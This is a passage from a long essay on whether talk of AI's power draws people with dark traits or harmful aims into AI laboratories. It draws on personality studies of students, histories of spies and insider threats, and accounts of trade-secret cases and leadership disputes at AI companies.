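Studies can better show whether people with dark traits want certain kinds of work if they measure people before the work can change them. Anna Vedel and Dorthe Thomsen gave personality questionnaires to 487 new Danish students of psychology, law, political science and economics or business, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Triad across academic majors* (2017). The students had chosen their subjects but not begun their studies, according to The Psychologist, so the teaching could not have shaped their answers. Economics and business students had the highest scores for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and psychology students had low ones. The differences between subjects included medium and large ones by the usual standards of psychology.

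Other studies have found a similar ranking. *Machiavellianism most pronounced in students of politics and law* (Hedrih, 2023) reports on research in which students of social work, nursing and education scored lowest. Men scored much higher than women in every subject, so part of the difference between subjects such as law and nursing may only reflect how many men study each. *Un(desirable) traits* (Holubova, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study of 400 students, also found higher dark-trait scores in business, law and economics. Natural sciences and engineering, the subjects closest to AI research, were not in the high-scoring group.

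Students may choose law or business for the power, for the salary, because their parents did, or to avoid other work. Scientific Frontline's *Dark personality levels relate to people’s job interests and chosen careers* (2026) describes a study that compared questionnaire scores with official occupational records. People with high scores on a general measure of dark personality were less interested in social and artistic professions and less likely to enter them. People who avoid these professions end up in other jobs, whether or not those jobs offer power, and the effect on any one occupation can be small. Suppose 10% of people with dark traits take social or artistic jobs, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 90% of people with dark traits work in other occupations, compared with 80% of everyone else, so they are only about 1.13 times as likely to do so.

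Different dark traits may also lead to different careers. Jonason, Wee and colleagues, in *Niche-specialization at work*, predicted that psychopathic people would prefer practical careers, that narcissists would prefer artistic, enterprising and social ones, and that Machiavellians would avoid caring for others. They report that surveys of 424 and 274 people generally supported these predictions. Narcissists may therefore like some of the professions that people with dark personalities in general avoid. Ellwood (2023), in *Grandiose narcissists prefer careers in science and business*, reports that grandiose narcissism was associated with an interest in science and business, while vulnerable narcissism, the more insecure kind, was associated with an interest in the arts and in social and applied work.

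The link between grandiose narcissism and science is one of the few results here that connect dark traits with research. *Personality Shadows*, a study of 2,387 Greek university students, reports another. Students with moderate Machiavellianism and narcissism but low psychopathy, a group the study calls "tactful manipulators", tended to choose information sciences. But they also favoured humanities, law, social sciences and economics, so the result hardly singles out people who work with computers.

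Surveys designed to measure interest in power have produced conflicting results. Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident* describes a study of more than 600 students at an American university, in which those with dark traits were drawn to leadership roles in business, politics and law. In a survey of professionals and students that looked specifically for interest in careers with prestige, power and opportunities for manipulation, Machiavellianism and psychopathy did not predict people's preferences, and narcissism predicted them only weakly. All these studies also depend on people describing themselves honestly, which skilled manipulators may not do.

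### Cheating at dice in India and Denmark

Economists can measure dishonesty without asking about it by having people roll a die in private and paying them according to the numbers they report. Nobody can tell whether a single reported six is a lie, but honest rolls average about 3.5. Over 40 rolls, an honest player will average more than 4.1 only about 1% of the time, so someone who reports an average of 5 is almost certainly cheating.

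In a 2017 study, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang used a game like this with college students in India. The students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also tested government nurses, and those who cheated more were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, which suggests that behavior in the game is related to conduct on the job. In a 2019 study, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues used a similar game with students in Denmark, but there the dishonest students were less interested in public service and preferred the private sector.

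Government jobs carry authority in both India and Denmark, so the attraction of power alone would not explain why the two results differ. The simplest explanation is that dishonest people go where they expect to gain the most, though the two studies also differ in their students and in the jobs that count as public service. In India a government post is secure, often pays better than the alternatives and may come with opportunities to take bribes. Denmark has very little corruption, and Barfort and colleagues found that the dishonest students there cared more about money, which graduates can usually earn more of in private firms.

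If this explanation is right, AI laboratories could attract dishonest applicants with their salaries alone, whatever anyone says about AI's power. How easily an employee could get away with abusing the job would matter too. But dishonest people don't necessarily have harmful aims. A student who lies about a die roll for a little extra money may have no wish to hurt or rule over anyone.

### What self-selection does to a pool of applicants

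Even with strong self-selection, people with a rare trait can remain a small minority of applicants. Suppose 1% of people have some trait, and they are three times as likely as everyone else to apply for a certain job (3% compared with 1%). Out of 10,000 people, 3 of the 100 with the trait would apply, along with 99 of the 9,900 without it. People with the trait would then be 3 of the 102 applicants, or about 2.9%.

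In general, if a share *b* of the population has the trait and those people are *m* times as likely to apply, their share of the applicants is *mb* / (*mb* + 1 − *b*). With *b* at 1%, the result moves with the multiplier as follows:

| How many times as likely to apply | Share of applicants with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 9.2% |

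As long as the trait is rare, doubling how likely people with it are to apply, relative to everyone else, roughly doubles their share of applicants. If 1% of people have the trait, they would have to be 99 times as likely to apply as everyone else to make up half of the applicants.

The studies of students suggest roughly which multipliers are realistic. Psychologists usually call a difference between two groups medium if it is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) and large if it is about 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve and the average applicant scores half a standard deviation above the average person, about 3.4% of applicants will be above the level that only 1% of the population exceeds, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 3.5. A large difference gives about 6.4% and a multiplier of nearly 7. These figures may be too high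 for most jobs, because the largest differences that Vedel and Thomsen found were between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring academic subjects, not between one subject and the public. Babiak's sample also gives a reason not to rely on bell curves, since it had a lower average than the community sample but more extreme scorers.

Buhler's point about men has a smaller effect. If men are twice as likely as women to have the trait, and 1% of a population with equal numbers of each has it, then about 1.3% of men and 0.7% of women do. In a field that is 80% male, 1.2% of people would have the trait, a fifth more than in the population. This increase would exist even if men and women with the trait were no more drawn to AI than other men and women.

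None of these studies measured the staff of an AI laboratory, so a multiplier for capabilities research has to be estimated from other occupations. The closest evidence about attitudes to powerful technology may be a 2020 study by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues on mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind onto a computer. People high in Machiavellianism were much more likely to approve of it, even after the researchers controlled for their general moral views. But approving of an imaginary technology is weak evidence that someone would train for years to build a real one.

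Comparisons with other occupations could overstate or understate how much AI research attracts people with dark traits. Laboratory jobs differ from the careers in which these traits seem most common. A junior researcher spends most of the day on code and experiments, manages few people if any, and could gain authority faster in law, politics or business. That suggests a multiplier close to 1, or even below it. But if ambitious people come to see AI as the world's main source of power, the mix of applicants might begin to resemble the mix in those fields. Talk of AI's power could then change who applies as well as how many people do.

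Most people with dark traits would not have harmful aims, so an even smaller share of applicants would mean harm. Suppose one in ten people with the trait has such aims, and nobody else does. With a multiplier of 3, about 0.3% of applicants would have harmful aims, compared with 0.1% of the population. Among 1,000 extra researchers, that would be about three people instead of one. The number could be higher if people with harmful aims were more eager to apply than others with the same trait, which is plausible because they would have a use for the power.

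## Do harmful insiders join to do harm, or turn after joining?

The share of applicants with harmful aims counts only people who have those aims when they apply. Some employees join with ordinary motives and decide years later to steal, spy or sabotage. In security, an insider is anyone whose job gives them trusted access to an organisation's systems, secrets or decisions. The kind of people attracted by talk of AI's power matters a great deal if most harmful insiders join in order to do harm. If most turn after joining, a laboratory could hire only well-meaning people and still end up with dangerous ones.

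AI labs are too new to have a long record of harmful insiders, but governments, nuclear plants and banks have dealt with them for decades.

### Americans who spied

In 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades. The US Department of Defense responded by setting up a research centre on personnel security, which has studied American spies ever since. Its first report on them, Wood and Wiskoff's *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (1992), covered 117 people. The fourth, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covered 209.

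Herbig records how 207 of them began. Of these, 120 (58%) volunteered, most often by approaching a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, friends 22 and relatives eight. Fischer, in *Treason 101*, found a similar pattern in a government database of spies up to 1998: 62% had volunteered, and foreign services had recruited fewer than a quarter. Many of the same people must appear in both datasets, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

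In these figures, a volunteer is someone who made the first approach, whether on the first day of a job or after 20 years in it. Herbig's tables don't count how many people took a job in order to spy, so we have to look for them in individual cases.

Cuba provides the clearest cases of people who were recruited as spies before they took jobs with access to secrets. Its intelligence service recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. In 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba for training, which included practice at lie-detector tests, and afterwards both made careers in the US government. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and spied for 17 years. A Cuban official also recruited Kendall Myers, a university lecturer, and told him to find work that would give him access to secrets.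 He became an analyst at the State Department.

Other countries had less success. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American who had studied in Shanghai, about $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and the CIA, but neither hired him. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman who sent publicly available information to North Korea, plotted to get a government job and to place others in jobs with access to secrets.

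These five people make up about 2% of Herbig's 209. She doesn't describe every case in detail, but even if there were four times as many like them, they would be fewer than one in ten. In *The Psychology of Espionage* (2014), the psychiatrist David Charney, who has interviewed convicted spies, also thinks that few people join an intelligence agency with a hidden plan to betray it, and that it is more common for their circumstances to change later. *Personnel Security*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, describes insider acts by employees who meant no harm when they joined but whose loyalties changed afterwards.

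The true share of spies who joined in order to spy is probably higher than the known cases suggest, because a trained agent is harder to catch than an employee who walks into an embassy on impulse. Suppose 5 of every 100 known spies joined in order to spy, and the authorities catch one in ten of these but half of all other spies. For every 100 known spies, there would then be 50 spies in total who joined in order to spy and 190 who didn't, so the true share would be about 21%, not 5%.

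People who join to do harm may also do more damage than their numbers suggest. Montes spied for 17 years and Myers for about 30, whereas only 56 of the 209 spies remained active for five years or more. Fischer found that the authorities caught almost 40% of volunteers before they could pass anything on, compared with 7% of recruited spies. A foreign service that places someone in a job can also train them and tell them what to look for.

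Some cases don't fit either description. In 1985 Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered secrets to the East Germans and the Soviets before he had any. He planned to start spying once his security clearance came through, but it isn't clear whether he had this in mind when he enlisted. Edward Snowden had already worked for the CIA and for a contractor when he took a job at Booz Allen Hamilton. He told the South China Morning Post that he took it to collect evidence about American surveillance. Herbig counts him because her figures include leaks to the press, though many people regard him as a whistleblower. His case shows that someone can turn while working in a field and then choose their next job in order to act.

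### What the spies wanted

Herbig's coders also assigned each person one main motive. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, and "ingratiation" means wanting to please someone.

| Main motive | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
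| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

About half of the spies acted mainly for money, and another quarter acted mainly out of loyalty to a different country or cause. The list of motives has no category for wanting to hurt or rule people, though disgruntlement can include a wish for revenge on an employer. Recognition, the motive closest to narcissism, was the main motive for only two spies, but it was at least a partial motive for 18 of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later.

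The coders had to infer these motives from press reports, court records and books, and caught spies tend to describe themselves generously. Wanting money can also reflect another motive. Herbig cites Charney, who interviewed three spies who had wanted money and concluded that the deeper motive was usually an unbearable feeling of failure. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, said he had wanted the money because it showed he was not a failure.

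Many of the spies had run into trouble shortly before they began spying. Of the 209, 68 were reportedly struggling with debt, 20 had marital problems, and 16 seem to have been finally triggered by a conflict at work or with another person. This suggests their situation changed after they joined. But without comparable figures for loyal colleagues, we can't tell how much these troubles raise the risk.

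### Nuclear plants, banks and bodyguards

Insiders have caused similar problems outside espionage. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They write that in many thefts at other guarded sites, the employees showed no sign of being untrustworthy until long after they were hired, and became criminals "only once on the job".

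Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear facility in Podolsk before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He did it for money, after inflation had destroyed the value of Russian salaries.

Political events can also change a trusted employee's loyalties. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent the army into the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, to remove armed separatists. Officials then suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused. That October two of them killed her. One, Beant Singh, was a long-serving guard and a favourite of hers. He took the job before the attack on the temple, so he can't have joined to avenge it.

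An employee can be coerced into doing harm without any change of loyalties. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland took the families of two bank managers hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of being a willing accomplice, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan point out that background checks cannot stop people from trying to protect their families.

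At least one person who attacked a nuclear plant seems to have returned to work there in order to do so. Rodney Wilkinson set off explosives at South Africa's unfinished Koeberg nuclear plant in 1982 for the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting apartheid. He later said that he had worked at the plant, taken its plans to the ANC and then returned to carry out the attack. Most sabotage at nuclear sites has been less ambitious, and many of the people responsible apparently wanted to send management a message rather than release radioactivity.

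Bunn and Sagan chose their cases for their lessons, so we can't use them to estimate what share of insiders turn after joining. "No indication" of dishonesty is also weaker than evidence of honesty, since someone planning harm would try to hide it. Nuclear plants and intelligence agencies also investigate applicants before hiring them. They may employ few people who joined to do harm because they turn such people away. If so, an organisation with looser checks would employ more.

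### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland since 1980. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

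The FBI traced the spores genetically to a flask in Ivins's care. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night shortly before the letters were sent, and could not give investigators a convincing reason. Investigators thought he wanted to rescue the troubled anthrax vaccine programme, on which he had worked for much of his career, by making it look indispensable.

The circumstantial case against Ivins is substantial but falls short of proof. Critics point out that many other people had access to spores from the flask. A National Research Council panel reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. Some of Ivins's former colleagues doubt that he could have prepared so much dried anthrax without anyone noticing. The FBI had also spent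 years investigating the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a government settlement worth $5.8 million. However, a panel that studied Ivins's psychiatric records thought they supported the FBI's conclusion.

If the FBI was right, Ivins turned after about two decades in the job. His alleged motive, saving his vaccine programme, can't have been why he joined, because he had no programme then. But investigators also found that before the army hired him, he had been obsessed with a women's student society and had broken into one of its houses. The psychiatric panel said his history should have disqualified him from the work. Better screening might therefore have kept him out even though he had no plan to attack anyone when he joined, so his case is poor evidence that only events after hiring matter.

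### A. Q. Khan's change of employer

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations by spinning it in centrifuges. The same machines can enrich uranium for bombs. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and a few months later Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. That autumn his employer asked him to translate secret centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, knowing the designs and which companies supplied the parts, and later ran the country's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

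The dates suggest that Khan turned after joining, since he had been in the job for two years when India carried out its test. But he already had a grievance when he started work, because Pakistan had lost a war with India months earlier, in December 1971, and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. He could have gone to the Netherlands with a plan, but no clear evidence of one has emerged.

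Khan's loyalty to Pakistan doesn't explain everything he did later. His network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and by then wealth and fame seem to have mattered more to him. If a Dutch firm had asked him in 1972 whether he wanted to spread nuclear weapons around the world, he might have truthfully said no.

### Aum Shinrikyo's scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, built its own weapons laboratory, so it didn't need to place anyone in an existing one. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had started the group as a yoga school in the 1980s. It attracted science graduates, including Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology, and Masami Tsuchiya, an organic chemist. Endo worked on biological weapons, and Tsuchiya made the nerve agent sarin. Members released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people in all.

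Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and used them to kill, but the harmful aims came from its leadership. Most members joined for yoga, meditation and the promise of enlightenment. Asahara also advertised supernatural powers, including levitation, so a wish for power may have attracted some of them, though very probably not a wish to gas commuters. The scientists adopted the leadership's aims, or went along with them, after years of obedience, isolation and apocalyptic teaching.

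On the FBI's account, Ivins acted against his employer's wishes, and on the usual account, so did Khan. Endo and Tsuchiya did what their leader wanted. Statistics on insiders leave out cases like theirs because nobody betrayed the organisation. If the head of an AI company had harmful aims, the company could likewise do great damage through employees who had no such aims when they joined.

### If most people turn later

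Among harmful insiders who get caught, more turned after joining than joined intending to do harm. This makes grievances, money, ideology and outside pressure more important than the motives of new recruits. In the earlier example, three of 1,000 extra researchers had harmful aims from the start. If another ten would turn during their careers, perfect screening of recruits for harmful aims would stop three of the 13, while halving the number who turn would stop five.

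These numbers are invented, and ten is probably too many if we count only spying. More than four million Americans held security clearances in 2015, but Herbig found 67 people who began to spy between 1990 and 2015, and many of them had no clearance. Thefts that involve no foreign government would add to the total, and some have happened at AI companies. Most people who turn would not have harmful aims in the sense used here.

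Who joins still matters, because some people are more likely to turn than others. Herbig describes a 2006 study by Stephen Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, which compared spies with employees who had sabotaged computer systems. Most people in both groups had predispositions that raised the risk, such as chronic resentment or a habit of breaking rules, and in most cases stressful events then contributed. Talk of AI's power could therefore do harm by attracting people who hold grudges or crave recognition, even if none of them plan to hurt anyone when they join.

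It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI laboratories. An unhappy AI researcher can usually leave for a competitor, often for more money. This gives them an alternative to revenge, but also a reason to take secrets with them. A company is also less able than a government to investigate an applicant's past or watch for contact with foreign intelligence services.

Talk of AI's power can also affect the laboratory staff whom lc thought it safe to warn. A researcher who becomes convinced that AI will decide which country rules the world may feel that their own country must have it, as Khan felt about the bomb. Another may conclude that their employer is about to seize power and that sabotage is justified.

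## Are people with harmful aims already working at AI laboratories?

If lc's sentence about DeepMind and OpenAI referred to psychopaths, it accused people without naming them. Prosecutors, employers and former colleagues have since accused several people at AI companies of theft, dishonesty or wanting too much control. These accusations deserve different weight, because a jury hears both sides before convicting, while an employer's lawsuit gives only the employer's version and a colleague's view of someone's character is an opinion.

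Some psychopaths almost certainly work at AI laboratories, as they do at other employers of similar size. In Babiak's comparison, 0.2% of the community sample reached the threshold for psychopathy. A company that hired 5,000 people at random from that population would employ about ten psychopaths on average, with about a one in 22,000 chance of employing none. Laboratories don't hire at random, but even if their hiring excluded nine in ten psychopaths, a staff of 5,000 would still have a 63% chance of including at least one.

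This isn't enough to support the "already inside" reply, because most people with dark traits don't have harmful aims. The reply is right only if some people at the laboratories do have them.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models.

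Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claim that an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

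A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco found him guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that they had not shown this and threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

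The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. At the trial his lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. They also said prosecutors had failed to show that he intended to use them to benefit his company or China, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, but this government decision adds nothing to what the court found. One of the companies, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, denied having invested in Zhisuan.

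Ding seems to have wanted to run a successful company. The Wire China (2026), which sent a reporter to the trial, describes his pitch to investors in Beijing in November 2023 as an attempt to become an entrepreneur, the career he dreamed of. He may also have felt some loyalty to China. In an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, he wrote that he planned to help the country build computing infrastructure of an international standard. But the application is weak evidence of his motive, because people who apply for government money tend to describe their plans in terms the government will like.

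At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and said that Ding had hurt people along the way. Ding was a thief who cared little about the people he cheated, but prosecutors didn't have to prove that he wanted to hurt or rule over anyone. They say he began copying files three years after Google hired him, so he also fits the pattern of employees who turn against their employer after joining.

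### xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in early 2024. He was one of about 20 early engineers on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had broad access to the company's confidential information. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaching his confidentiality agreement.

The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) gives xAI's account. Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares in the summer of 2025. On the day all the money became available to him, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system. To hide this, he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's further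 claim that, when the company confronted him, he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

Li did not respond to the San Francisco Standard's request for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that at a hearing on 2 September 2025 his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order, but said parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. Invoking the right against self-incrimination isn't an admission of guilt, and lawyers routinely advise it when charges are possible.

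Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the order the same day. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed that its confidential information had been deleted. Lin found the evidence strong enough for a temporary order, which requires much less evidence than a final judgment.

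OpenAI then withdrew its offer, and Li never started work there, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's commentary *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming it had encouraged Li and other employees to bring secrets with them. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 and again, for good, in June. She said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose confidential information or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that she distinguished asking a new recruit about past work from encouraging theft.

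Those rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and don't settle what Li did, so xAI's account of him remains an allegation. If it is true, he took one American laboratory's code to help him at another. This would be a serious breach of trust, but it would have more to do with rivals competing fiercely for the same few engineers than with any wish to hurt people.

### People who would accept replacement by AI

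In July 2025 Michael Druggan, who worked on AI models at xAI, wrote on X that he would consider a true superintelligence a worthy successor to humanity. He didn't want it to serve human interests. He hoped it would like people and give them a good future, but if it decided that their atoms had a better use, he would accept that. When another user said he wanted his child to live, Druggan called this selfish. Druggan soon left xAI, and Elon Musk attributed this to philosophical disagreements.

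A few prominent people have expressed related views. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it for good results), helped lead a DeepMind office in Canada until 2023. He has argued in public talks that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. Musk says that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark tells a similar story about Page in his book *Life 3.0*. Both accounts come from people who disagreed with Page.

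The reasoning behind such views can be impartial. If what matters is how much happiness, understanding or beauty exists, and not who experiences it, then a future full of AI minds could be better than one full of people. Someone who thinks this may take no pleasure in human deaths and may hope that nobody suffers. We can distinguish this view from malice by asking whether the person would be pleased if AI and humanity both flourished, as Druggan apparently would be.

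Critics can reply that this makes little difference to the parent whose child dies. A person who would let an AI kill everyone, against the wishes of nearly all of them, seems to show the same disregard for others' interests that makes a desire for power harmful. The reply has some force, but Druggan wasn't asking for power for himself, and he gave a reason why other interests might outweigh human ones. He also wrote about what he would accept and didn't propose any action to bring it about.

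Even so, a laboratory has good reason to worry about staff who regard a takeover by AI as acceptable, because they have less reason to report a flaw that could lead to one. We don't know how many people at the laboratories agree with Druggan, and his departure gave those who do a reason to keep quiet.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote about each other

The people who run a laboratory have the most opportunity to misuse it. Ilya Sutskever's September 2017 email, which warned Musk that he could become a dictator, also addressed Altman. In it, Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement during the negotiations. They said they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

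Musk had written earlier that month that he would control the company at first, but that this would change quickly. He answered the email by saying that he had had enough, that the others could either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

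In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had given money. They denied it and said Musk had wanted control of the company for himself. The 2017 email became public through this litigation. A federal jury rejected his $150 billion suit on 18 May 2026, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The jury decided legal claims about OpenAI, so its verdict isn't evidence of whether Musk or Altman would misuse AGI.

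The email is better evidence than most corporate gossip because the writers knew both men well and were writing privately. But they were also bargaining over who would run the company, which gave them a reason to describe the other side as power-hungry. Whatever doubts they had about Altman, both writers kept working with him for years.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days.

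Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave her reasons in a 2024 podcast interview. She said he had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She also said the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had written a memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He confirmed this under oath in 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. But within days of the vote to remove Altman, Sutskever had said publicly that he regretted his part in it and had joined the employees demanding Altman's return.

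OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Altman said he had believed that a former director was harming OpenAI, and he apologised for not handling the situation with more grace and care. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the matter.

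These are the opinions of colleagues, one company-commissioned investigation and a partial apology, and no court has decided who was right. If everything Toner and Sutskever said is accurate, Altman deceived the people who were supposed to supervise him, which is alarming in the head of an AI laboratory whatever his reasons. But that wouldn't show what he wanted the power for. An executive may lie to directors because he thinks they will wreck a project that will benefit everyone, because he hates confrontation, or because he wants to rule. The behaviour can look the same in all three cases, and someone who treats colleagues well may still have harmful aims.

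Other complaints about laboratory leaders concern carelessness. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company, alleging that it had failed to prioritise safety while developing Grok and had fired him for saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). A ruling for Kim would establish that xAI punished an employee for raising concerns, but not that anyone there wanted Grok to hurt people.

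### How a company can seek power without ruthless staff

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called a group structurally power-seeking if it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, even if its members aren't selfish and don't want power for themselves. He was writing mainly about AI safety workers, who raise money, seek influence in governments and recruit students. But he added that most big companies, especially those building AGI, are also strongly power-seeking in this sense.

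A laboratory's staff might want only to make AI safe, but believe they can influence the industry only if their models are among the best. They would then need more chips and so more money, which would mean selling more products and hiring researchers away from competitors. Each step has a respectable reason but also makes the company more powerful. Ngo observes that outsiders then struggle to know how far to trust the stated motives, because self-interested people would often take the same steps.

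A harsher critic of the laboratories argues that they keep their safety projects and promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice. The critic's examples include OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, which reportedly never received it. An alignment researcher at a laboratory partly disagreed. In his experience, colleagues in capabilities research hate delaying a release but mind much less about giving up 5% of the company's computing power, which is enough for a lot of safety work. Another reader said Altman's removal was hard for the theory to explain, since a company that cared only about power would be unlikely to have dismissed its chief executive at the height of its success.

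Ngo's point weakens the "already inside" reply in two ways. First, the reply depends on the danger inside a laboratory coming from bad people, but a company full of kind people could still gather dangerous amounts of power. Second, Ngo expects struggles over AI to attract more people who are extremely good at winning them, as control of AI becomes widely seen as an important kind of power. If he is right, the people at the laboratories today are a poor guide to who will want to work there in a few years.

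### Evidence that staff mean well

The critic who thinks the laboratories keep only the promises that are easy to keep also says that many people there are well-meaning "in a deep way". This carries some weight, because describing them as cynics would have suited the critic's case better. It also matches lc's impression of laboratory staff.

People's sacrifices are better evidence of their aims than other people's opinions of them. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Someone who cared only about money or power would have signed. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back.

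In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That is many more people than the handful who resign on principle, and it makes it hard to believe that the typical employee is indifferent to how fast AI advances. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a fortune, and an ambitious employee might sign because a slower race would suit their own company. The signatories were also self-selected. Other employees may have stayed silent because they disagreed, were too busy or feared for their jobs, so we can't infer bad intentions from a missing name.

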